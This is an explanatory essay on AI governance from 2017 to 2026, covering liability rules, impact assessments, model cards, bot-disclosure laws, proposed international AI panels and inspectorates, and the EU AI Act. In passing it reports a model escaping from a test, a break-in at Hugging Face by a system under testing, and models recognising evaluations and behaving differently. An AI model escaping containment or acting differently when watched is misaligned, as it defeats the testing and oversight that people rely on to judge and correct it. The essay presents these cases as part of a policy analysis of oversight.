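In its work programme of 11 February 2025, the Commission said it planned to withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The US vice-president, JD Vance, had just criticised European regulation at an AI summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says American opposition may have influenced the decision, but that the proposal was already in trouble. Parliament's internal market committee had called it premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's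 *AI liability directive*. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, argued that it would have produced different rules in different countries, as IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reported. Her criticism was fair, since the proposal let countries favour claimants more and define fault in their own way, but it was also a reason to write a stricter law. The withdrawal became official on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

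The AI incidents of 2026 have reopened the argument. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal, including harm caused by a system during testing. The break-in at Hugging Face in July is an example. The company probably could not have claimed under the new product rules even if they had applied by then, because only human beings can do so, and a developer is not liable for a product it has neither put on the market nor put into service.

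In October 2026 the centrist parties that support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, disagreed about bringing back AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quoted a Green member: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." Product liability already covers exploding chargers. The harder cases are a rejected job applicant and a model that escapes from a test. Only the Commission can propose a new directive.

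The revised Product Liability Directive survived and will apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new rules. Software whose maker rewrites it every few weeks could soon be covered this way.

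Several countries will miss the deadline. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* reported no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Austria published a draft only in late October, and Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* recorded no government bill after consultation closed on 12 November. The delay matters because victims generally cannot sue a private company under a directive until the country has written it into national law.

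### Impact assessments

Liability helps people who know a machine has harmed them, but someone denied a loan or a welfare payment by a program may never find out why. Europe's old right against fully automated decisions became Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed one gap in that right. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score.

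Article 22 still works one person at a time. In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, proposed that public agencies should look for problems before they use a system on anyone. Its report *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, by Dillon Reisman, Jason Schultz, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, set out a procedure modelled partly on environmental reviews:

1. Before buying a system, the agency studies how it might affect different groups of people, and plans how to deal with any harm.
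2. The agency publishes this study, a description of the system, and a plan for giving outside researchers access to it.
3. The public comments, and the agency answers.
4. People who think the agency has ignored a serious problem can take their case to an oversight body or a court.
5. The agency repeats the assessment periodically, because the system and its uses will change.

Canada's federal government adopted a tool with the same name in 2019. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department answers more than 100 questions about a system, such as whether its decisions are reversible and whether the people affected are vulnerable. The resulting score places the system on one of four levels. The system may decide by itself at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two. Higher levels also require stricter outside review and fuller explanations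 to the people affected. Departments must publish the results of the assessment.

The Canadian version is stronger than AI Now's in one way, because a high score automatically triggers safeguards, whereas AI Now let the agency decide what to do about its findings. But Canada left out the public comment period, the researchers' access and the right to challenge an assessment. The department also fills in its own questionnaire, and good answers about precautions can lower the score. For example, a system that scores 55% belongs on the third level, but if the department earns at least 80% of the points available for precautions, the score drops by 15% and the system moves down to the second level, where no person has to make the decision.

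The shared name, "algorithmic impact assessment", is some evidence that Canadian officials drew on AI Now's proposal, but they also had long experience with privacy impact assessments. Canada requires agencies to assess their systems but left out most of the power that the proposal would have given outsiders to object. In the US, the Biden administration similarly required federal agencies to assess AI that could affect people's rights or safety, and the Trump administration's replacement policy of April 2025 kept an assessment for "high-impact" AI. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would require large companies to assess their systems, has failed repeatedly since 2019.

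### New York's task force and its hiring law

New York City tried to open up its own algorithms first. In August 2017 James Vacca, a city council member, proposed that agencies publish the source code of programs they used to police people, penalise them or target services at them, and let people enter their own data and see the result. City officials objected that this would expose the programs to hackers and reveal suppliers' secrets. The council settled for a task force to study the matter.

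The task force, which included Whittaker from AI Now, began meeting in 2018. Its members could not agree on what counted as an automated decision system. A broad definition would cover ordinary spreadsheets, while a narrow one would let agencies exclude the programs that worried people most. The city also refused to give members a list of the systems it used. Two members, Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, complained to the council in April 2019 that they could not write useful recommendations without real examples. The final report, published that November, gave general advice. Mayor Bill de Blasio appointed an official to manage the city's algorithms, but the next mayor, Eric Adams, abolished the post in 2022.

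In the meantime, New York City passed a narrower law, Local Law 144 of 2021, which applies to programs that substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring and promotion. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the program. An early draft would have stopped companies from selling unaudited programs, but the final law put the duty on employers. The city began to enforce the law in July 2023.

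The auditor mainly compares the selection rates of different groups, as in the four-fifths guideline that Tutt borrowed. If a program selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75, which is below four-fifths. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The employer may keep using the program if it publishes the figure, although a rejected candidate might then use the figure in a discrimination case.

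Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The city's rules cover a program only if its output outweighs every other factor or can override human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether that is so. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer without a report is breaking the law, has concluded that the law does not apply, or uses no such program. Wright and colleagues named this "null compliance".

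The city's inspectors did little to clear up the doubt. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the law. The department had received only two complaints. It had checked 32 companies and found one breach, while the auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible ones. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline went to the wrong place. Candidates rarely know that a program has rejected them, so inspectors who wait for complaints will usually have few cases to investigate.

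### From datasheets to system cards

Researchers meanwhile proposed that developers document what they build. In March 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues published *Datasheets for Datasets*. Makers of electronic components supply a datasheet that describes how each part performs and when it may fail, and *Datasheets for Datasets* proposed the same for AI training data. The data's creators would answer questions about why they collected it, whom it describes, whether those people consented, and which uses to avoid.

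*Model Cards for Model Reporting*, by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, followed in October. A model card is a one- or two-page document that explains what a trained model is for, how its makers tested it and how well it works for different groups. One sample card described a program that detects smiles. The program's overall accuracy looked good, but the card's results by group showed that it often labeled older men as smiling when they were not. Gebru, who also worked on this paper, had found the same sort of disparity in commercial face-analysis programs.

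The link between model cards and today's practice is unusually well documented. OpenAI published a model card for GPT-2 in 2019 that credited Mitchell and colleagues, and in 2023 it named model cards as an inspiration for its GPT-4 "system card". A system card also describes the safeguards around a model, such as filters and monitoring. Leading companies' system cards can run to more than a hundred pages and report tests for hacking, help with biological weapons and deception. They devote far less space to the differences between groups that Mitchell and colleagues cared about most.

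Developers have been less willing to describe their data. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University and other institutions, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in the 2025 edition. Part of the fall came from tougher questions and newly added companies, so the averages are not strictly comparable. In 2025, IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and Meta fell from 60 to 31. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

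Voluntary documents also tend to lack detail where it would be most useful. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face in *What's documented in AI?*. About three-quarters had a section on training, but fewer than one in five had a section on the model's limitations. Companies can also choose when to publish voluntary documents. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and released its model card about three weeks later. California restricted that choice in 2026, when it began to require the largest developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model.

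### Bots that must identify themselves

The simplest disclosure rule requires a machine to identify itself as a machine. Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist, proposed a "Turing red flag" law in 2016. A British law of 1865 had required someone to walk in front of a motor vehicle with a red flag, and Walsh wanted autonomous systems to give a similar warning at the start of any interaction. The European Parliament included the idea in its 2017 resolution, in a model "licence" under which designers should make robots identifiable as robots. In May 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a program that telephoned a hair salon and booked an appointment in a convincing human voice that even said "um". After complaints, Google promised that Duplex would identify itself.

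California passed the first notable law that September, mainly out of concern about fake accounts in elections. Since July 2019 it has been illegal there to use a bot online to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot does not break the law. The law is much narrower than Walsh's general duty. It applies only to large public websites, requires an intent to mislead, and does not let private citizens sue.

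Companies have good reason not to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. A chatbot that did not identify itself sold as well as skilled staff. When it said at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80%, apparently because customers assumed it was less knowledgeable and caring. The result supports a legal duty to disclose, since an honest company would otherwise lose sales to a dishonest one. But disclosure also led some customers to turn down an offer they would have accepted from an equally competent person.

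Later laws focus on chatbots that act as friends or companions. Since November 2025, New York has required regular reminders to users that they are not talking to a human. A similar California law took effect in January 2026. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must remind users it knows are children at least every three hours. Unlike the 2019 law, the new California law lets people sue if a violation injures them.

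## 2017–2026: proposals for world institutions

A national law on product safety or chatbots applies only within its own country, but a company can train a model in one country and sell it in a hundred others. From 2017, researchers, companies and governments proposed global institutions, most of them modelled on an existing one. A panel like the IPCC would tell governments what scientists know, and would need little more than money and good authors. An inspectorate like the IAEA would check what developers were doing, so it would need the right to enter buildings and read records. A shared laboratory like CERN, the European physics centre near Geneva, would build AI itself, with as many computers and staff as a large company.

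### The French and Canadian panel

In 2018 France and Canada proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence and compared it to the IPCC. It would bring together experts from universities, business, campaign groups and governments to analyse the effects of AI. The United States was the only G7 country to withhold support. Officials in the first Trump administration thought the panel would duplicate the OECD's work and might lead to rules that held back American companies.

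By the time the United States agreed to join, in May 2020, the plan had become the Global Partnership on AI, with a secretariat at the OECD. American officials now presented it as a way for democracies to counter China. The partnership began that June with 14 countries and the EU. Its experts worked in groups on responsible AI, data, jobs and commercial uses. They ran projects and published reports, but never produced a regular assessment of the whole field, the function that had justified comparing the plan to the IPCC. In July 2024 the members merged the partnership with the OECD's own AI programme. The merged body kept the name and brought together 44 countries.

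### The two panels that came later

Two other bodies took up that function. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government won agreement for an expert panel on AI, which Quartz reported was inspired by the UN's climate panel. This led to the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. Governments nominate advisers, but in the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain that the advisers gave "technical feedback only" and that the writers had full discretion over the text and made no policy recommendations. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI also reviewed drafts, so they could comment on findings about themselves but not veto them.

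The United Nations moved more slowly and involved more governments. In 2023, Secretary-General Guterres set up an advisory body, which recommended a scientific panel. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the steps that followed. In 2024, all 193 member states promised to cooperate more closely on AI. In August 2025, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can discuss it. Meetings of the Dialogue are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

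The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). China and Russia voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | Governments nominate them; a bureau that governments elect selects them | The chair and his team; governments nominate only advisers | The Secretary-General proposes them; the General Assembly appoints them |
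| Who approves the text | Governments approve the summary line by line | The chair and the writers | The panel itself |
| Published by December 2026 | Six full assessments since 1990 | An interim report (2024), full reports (2025 and 2026) and shorter updates | A preliminary report (July 2026) |

A full IPCC assessment takes five years or more, but a government that has approved a sentence about the climate cannot easily dismiss it later. Both AI panels gave up this advantage for speed and independence. Speed matters a great deal in this field because any text that governments had spent five years negotiating would describe systems that nobody used any more. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from tasks of less than ten minutes a year earlier.

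The drawback is that a government can stop participating. The United States nominated an adviser for the first safety report but is not among the 29 countries that did so for the second, although most of the leading AI companies are American.

Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The safety report's second edition was narrowed to risks from the most capable systems, partly to leave wider questions to the UN. The UN panel's preliminary report covers the economy, human rights, culture and child safety as well as security. In it, the panel warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's abilities, according to the United Nations (2026), which expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

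Neither panel clearly grew out of the French and Canadian plan. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, traces the UN panel to the advisory body's recommendation. All of these proposals copied the IPCC, so they would look alike even if nobody at Bletchley or the UN had remembered the French and Canadian plan.

### An inspectorate for AI

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Olivia Erdélyi, a legal scholar in New Zealand, and Judy Goldsmith, an American computer scientist, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organisation. They worried that countries would write conflicting rules for products that cross borders, such as driverless cars. The organisation would start with few powers, as a forum where experts and governments discussed policy. Its founders could later give it a larger regulatory role if enough countries supported it.

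In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two other founders of the company wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for projects above a certain level of ability or computing power. This international authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, limit how widely they released a model, and set requirements for how securely they stored it. Smaller projects would need no licences or audits. OpenAI suggested that companies could first follow some of the rules voluntarily, and that individual countries could then enforce them.

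In 2015, Altman had wanted a national regulator to do some of this. The power to restrict models anywhere in the world was new. Even the IAEA has no power that strong, since it cannot shut down a reactor.

#### What made nuclear inspection possible

The IAEA's inspectors can measure the materials a bomb needs, plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are scarce and hard to make. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships out 30. It should have 110 left. If inspectors find only 101, nine kilograms are missing, and the IAEA treats eight as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors also seal containers, install cameras and wipe surfaces for traces of radioactive dust.

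Nuclear inspections depended on politics as much as physics. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to let inspectors account for their nuclear material, in return for help with nuclear power. The United States and the Soviet Union supported the treaty because neither wanted more nuclear rivals, and it did not oblige either to accept the same inspections.

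Even so, the system failed badly in Iraq, which worked on a bomb at undeclared sites. Inspectors learned the extent of this work only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA has since asked countries to grant it wider access, but not all have agreed.

#### What inspectors would count instead

Computing power is the closest equivalent in AI to plutonium. An inspectorate could keep a register of advanced chips, visit large data centres and compare the work each could have done with the work in its records. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If its records account for 15 million, 6.6 million are missing. The earlier example was a ban on training runs above 10^26 calculations. At the speed of the H100 chips in that example, the missing hours would allow about 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the limit. The inspectors could conclude that nobody had secretly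 trained a model above the limit there, though a developer might have divided the job among a dozen such sites.

This check would work only if the records were accurate. Verifying them would mean examining what customers had used the chips for, which companies and armies would both resist.

A finished model is much harder to track than the chips that trained it. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up two terabytes at two bytes each and fits on a portable drive. Copying a model also leaves the original in place, so an inventory check would not reveal the theft as it would with plutonium. An AI inspectorate could therefore monitor large training runs fairly well, but could do little about models that anyone can download.

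*Learning from the past for designing AI global governance systems* (Greenspon, 2020) lists conditions that shape international regulation, including how hard it is to enter the industry, how much national security is at stake, and how easily companies can avoid the rules. Greenspon thought the AI industry was relatively easy to enter. That is no longer true for developers of the most capable models, as Bengio and colleagues count hundreds of billions of dollars in announced spending on data centres. A few very large developers are easier to inspect than thousands of small ones. But Greenspon also expected countries to compete more over AI as they came to see it as a source of strength or a threat, and this competition has made it harder for them to agree on inspections.

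The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the leading powers keep their nuclear weapons while inspectors monitored other countries, but an AI inspectorate would work mostly in the United States and China. A closer precedent may be the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on medium-range missiles, which let each side's inspectors visit the other's bases. That treaty was signed almost four decades after the first Soviet nuclear test.

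#### Who wants an inspectorate in 2026

In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing of the most capable models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Neither the United States nor China had joined them (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI*, 2026). The American government had already rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control" of AI (quoted in the Deccan Herald).

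OpenAI's request has become more modest. *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier* (Linford, 2026) describes the company as promoting American-led rules in competition with the plan for a UN watchdog. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, Altman asked for quick reporting of incidents and common standards for measuring risk, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei went somewhat further and asked for ways for states to verify each other's conduct. No government has published a draft treaty that would give inspectors a right of entry, so the inspectorate is still a proposal.

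### A "CERN for AI"

In The New York Times in July 2017, Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who had sold an AI start-up to Uber, called for an international AI laboratory. He thought university teams were too small for the hardest problems and companies had little reason to do unprofitable research. CERN had shown that thousands of scientists from many countries could work on one large project. Marcus suggested that a similar laboratory for AI could teach machines to read well enough to make sense of medical research.

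His aim was better AI, and oversight was hardly part of it. Others later hoped that a shared laboratory would also make AI safer by replacing a race between companies with one careful project. In 2023 OpenAI mentioned that major governments could set up such a project, which existing developers could join. But a laboratory would end the race only if everyone else stopped, so governments would have to forbid competing work and would face all the difficulties of a ban. CERN never needed a monopoly, because no company was trying to build a rival particle collider.

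Europe has used the name for something closer to Marcus's idea. In February 2025 von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large data centres where European researchers and companies could train models, and compared it to a CERN for AI. That November the European Commission also started a €107 million pilot network for scientists who use AI. This is a small sum compared with what private developers spend. Marcus wanted one laboratory with a common goal, but most of the European money is meant for computers that users will use for their own projects. Neither scheme gives Europe power over models that others build.

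### The Council of Europe's convention

In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty requires countries to ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, each country may either apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the rules, and Ukraine chose other measures. The treaty does not cover national security and creates no inspectors.

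By October 2026 the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but the Dutch Treaty Database recorded only one ratification, by the EU in May. According to the Council of Europe, the treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them by the Council's own members. The EU is not a member, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three members. If they all did so on 15 December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027.

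Ratification will change little inside the EU, which told the Council it would apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act. It would matter more in countries that have no such law.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain will lead the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree on four "guardrails". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets them out:

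- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks
- the public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, with bad actors unable to get hold of it.

Nobody yet knows how to guarantee the first of these. The day before Burnham announced the plan, Britain's AI Security Institute warned him in a letter that there were "no known methods" for making a model behave consistently as its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). The guardrail on independent experts comes closest to inspection, but Burnham has not said who would choose the experts or whether a company could refuse them. The institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

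The G20 is a difficult place to ask for more oversight. On 2 September 2026 its members, including China and Russia, endorsed an American text, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026). According to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026), they agreed to favour existing regulators over new ones. Burnham could argue that his guardrails do not require a new regulator, although without one they would also be easier to ignore. The guardrails are still pending, because the summit that would adopt them is due in Manchester in November 2027, as Barker (2026) noted in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*.

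### Why evidence has gone further than inspection

A scientific panel can work without the consent of the countries it writes about. Bengio's team finished its second report without an American adviser, and the UN panel began work even though the United States had voted against it. But if the United States and China refused to join an inspectorate, it would have few leading developers to inspect.

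Governments also risk less by supporting a panel, which may embarrass them but cannot stop a project or see military secrets. This helps explain why China voted for the UN panel in February but did not join the September call for tests and oversight. Similarly, in the talks on autonomous weapons, large majorities have supported reports and consultations, but governments have not agreed on binding rules.

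Inspectors would also need a standard to apply, and AI has no equivalent of the IAEA's threshold of eight kilograms of plutonium. Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes less accurate every year as training methods improve. Testing the model directly would be better, but Bengio and colleagues found that this had become less reliable because models more often recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently. A country that failed an inspection could therefore plausibly argue that the test was at fault.

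This last problem also limits the panels, which have no right to see unreleased models or demand a company's records. They depend on what researchers can find out and what developers choose to publish. To get better evidence regularly, they would need some of the access that governments have refused to give inspectors. For now, a few national testing bodies have part of that access by agreement with the companies.

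## 2018–2026: the EU AI Act and the early ideas inside it

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal right to examine the most capable AI models on the EU market, a stronger power than any global body has obtained. The right comes from the AI Act, a 2024 law that applies directly in all 27 member states. Most of the Act deals with more ordinary systems, such as programs that rank job applicants, and its structure comes from product-safety rules much older than the debate about AI.

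### From ethics guidelines to a law

In June 2018 the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people from companies, universities and campaign groups. An impact assessment by the European Commission dates the preparatory work for the Act from this appointment. The group published draft guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and issued a final version in April 2019. SCL's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) sets out the requirements that "trustworthy AI" should meet, of which there are seven:

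- human agency and oversight
- robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability.

The guidelines were soft law but more thorough than most. The Australian consultant Roger Clarke had merged 30 sets of AI principles into a list of 50. The expert group's text covered 37 of the 50, and nearly all the others covered far fewer. It also came with a checklist for developers, which the Commission asked companies and public authorities to test, according to euRobotics' *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) published by the European Commission*.

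One member, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, complained that the group had weakened the text under pressure from industry. He had helped draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens. The final guidelines called them "critical concerns" instead. Two months later, however, the group recommended a ban on scoring people on a mass scale.

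The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 proposed binding rules, but only for high-risk uses. In general, both the sector and the particular use had to be risky. A hospital's appointment system would not normally qualify, although healthcare is a risky sector. As an exception, recruitment programs would qualify in any sector. A leaked draft had also discussed banning facial recognition in public places for three to five years, but the published paper only called for a debate.

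Parliament asked for a law on AI ethics in October 2020, and the Commission published its draft Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by their intended use. It would ban a few uses, impose heavy duties on others, require disclosure for some, and leave the rest alone.

This method did not suit models like the one behind ChatGPT, which have no single intended use. When national governments agreed their position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, they included general-purpose systems but left the details to the Commission. Parliament added duties for the models themselves in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead, partly to protect European start-ups. The deal reached on 9 December kept binding duties, with heavier ones for the most capable models. According to European Sources Online, Parliament approved the final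 text in March 2024 and the governments in May. The Act entered into force on 1 August.

### The older product-safety system

Since 1985 the EU has regulated many products by a common method. Lawmakers write broad safety requirements, and private European standards bodies work out the technical details. A maker that follows the published standards can presume its product meets the law. The maker checks the product, keeps a file of evidence, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark found on most European appliances.

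The maker of an electric kettle can do all of this itself. A company that makes a riskier product, such as a pacemaker, must pay a "notified body" to check its work. A notified body is usually a private testing company that a national authority has approved. National inspectors can test products already on sale and order companies to withdraw them.

The EU updated this system in 2008. In the preamble to the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), lawmakers wrote that the rules for high-risk AI should be consistent with the updated system. They therefore did not start from the FDA's system of prior approval.

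The borrowed system needs good standards, which are harder to write for AI than for kettles. Engineers can test whether a kettle's insulation withstands a certain voltage, but experts disagree about what makes a ranking of job applicants fair. A standards committee that defines fairness is also making a political choice, and companies can usually afford to send more people to its meetings than campaign groups can.

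### The working parts

Since February 2025 the Act has banned several uses of AI. They include manipulating people into seriously harmful decisions, treating people badly because of a score for their social behaviour, building face databases from pictures scraped off the internet, and reading the emotions of workers or pupils except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, and normally need permission from a court or an independent authority. The European Parliament had wanted to ban this police use completely. The Act does not cover military AI.

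Under the AI Act, a system can be high-risk if it is a safety part of a product that already needs outside assessment, such as a medical device or a lift. It can also be high-risk if it is used in one of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), policing, migration, and courts and elections. The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the training data, keep technical records, and give users clear instructions. The maker must also ensure that the system logs its activity, allows a person to oversee it, and is suitably accurate and secure.

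Before sale, a system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets these requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, makers of biometric systems need a notified body to assess them unless they fully apply published standards. In the other seven areas the maker assesses its own system.

Makers must register systems from seven of the eight areas in an EU database. Most of the database will be open to the public, but entries about policing and migration will not. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead.

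Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge credit or price life and health insurance must write a **fundamental rights impact assessment** before they first use a high-risk system. In it, they describe whom the system will affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They then notify a national authority of the results.

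**Disclosure.** Since August 2026, chatbots have had to tell people they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious, and anyone who publishes a deepfake has had to label it. Programs that generate text, pictures or sound must also add marks that a computer can detect.

The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most other systems. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a prohibited use, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. The limit is whichever amount is higher for large companies, and whichever is lower for small ones.

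Many of these parts resemble an earlier proposal, but the documents often point to a different origin:

| Part of the Act | Earlier proposal it resembles | Evidence of descent |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | The expert group's ban on mass scoring; campaigns against police facial recognition | Good for scoring, because the group was advising the Commission. Fair for facial recognition, because campaigners lobbied Parliament during the debate |
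| High-risk duties | The expert group's seven requirements | Strong: the preamble states that the rules should take the guidelines into account |
| Conformity assessment | Scherer's certificates and Tutt's approvals | None: the preamble cites EU product-safety law |
| Register | Parliament's 2017 register of robots | Weak: Parliament helped to write both, but the Act's register mainly lists uses of software |
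| Fundamental rights impact assessment | AI Now's algorithmic impact assessment | Weak: the Act ties it to the assessments in EU data protection law |
| Disclosure | Walsh's "red flag" law | Indirect: the expert group also wrote that people should know when they are dealing with AI |
| AI Office | Parliament's 2017 robotics agency | Weak: its main powers come from the late rules on models |
| Fines | Tutt's penalties for selling unapproved algorithms | None: EU competition and data protection law already based fines on turnover |

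The strongest link is from the guidelines to the high-risk duties, and it also includes a personal connection. Nathalie Smuha, who had coordinated the expert group's work, contrasts the EU's binding rules with the ethics guidelines that most regulators produced in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*. Lawmakers did not make all seven of the expert group's requirements binding. Environmental well-being, for instance, is mostly left to voluntary codes.

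### A CV-screening tool under the Act

Suppose a company in Dublin with yearly sales of €10 million writes a program that ranks job applications. It puts the program on sale in January 2028, and a supermarket chain buys it.

Recruitment is on the high-risk list. The Act lets a maker claim an exemption for a program that does only a narrow or preparatory task, but not for one that profiles people, as a program that ranks applicants does. The company must therefore assess the program, using the procedure in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*:

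1. It verifies that its quality management system, meaning its written procedures for design, testing and record-keeping, meets the Act's rules.
2. It examines its own technical documents to judge whether the program meets the high-risk requirements.
3. It verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the program after sale match those documents.

The company then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark, enters the program in the register and starts selling. The duties fall on different people:

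| Who | Main duties or powers |
|---|---|
| The Dublin company | Check the training data for bias, write the documents, assess the program, monitor it after sale, and report serious incidents |
| The supermarket chain | Follow the instructions, give trained staff authority to overrule the program, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the program |
| National authority | Demand documents, investigate complaints, order corrections or withdrawal, and impose fines |
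| A rejected applicant | May complain to the authority and ask the chain to explain the program's role in the decision |

As a private employer, the supermarket chain does not have to assess the effects on fundamental rights, but a public hospital that bought the same program would.

Under Tutt's scheme, a federal agency could have kept such a program off the market if, for example, it selected women at less than four-fifths of the rate for men. The AI Act sets no minimum ratio and does not require any official to see the Dublin company's evidence before the program goes on sale. The company must look for biases likely to cause unlawful discrimination and take suitable steps against them, and it is the first to judge whether those steps are enough.

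Public authorities check only a few systems in advance. When a biometric system meant for the police or immigration authorities needs an outside assessment, a public authority acts as the notified body. The AI Office will also be responsible for outside assessments of some systems it supervises, although it must delegate the work to notified bodies. These checks come closest to the agency Tutt proposed.

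### The threshold for the most capable models

The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if training it took more than 10^25 calculations.

A developer can estimate the figure before training begins. Training takes about six calculations for each of the model's parameters and each token, or piece of a word, in the training text. Two are used to produce a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 6 × 2×10^11 × 10^13 = 1.2×10^25 calculations, just over the threshold. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100 chips would finish the training in about five weeks. A model half the size, trained on the same text, would need 6×10^24 calculations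 and stay below the threshold.

A developer that expects to pass the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It may argue that its model is not dangerous. The Commission may add a smaller model to the class. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce any systemic risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. Developers of general-purpose models below the threshold must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must document how their models work.

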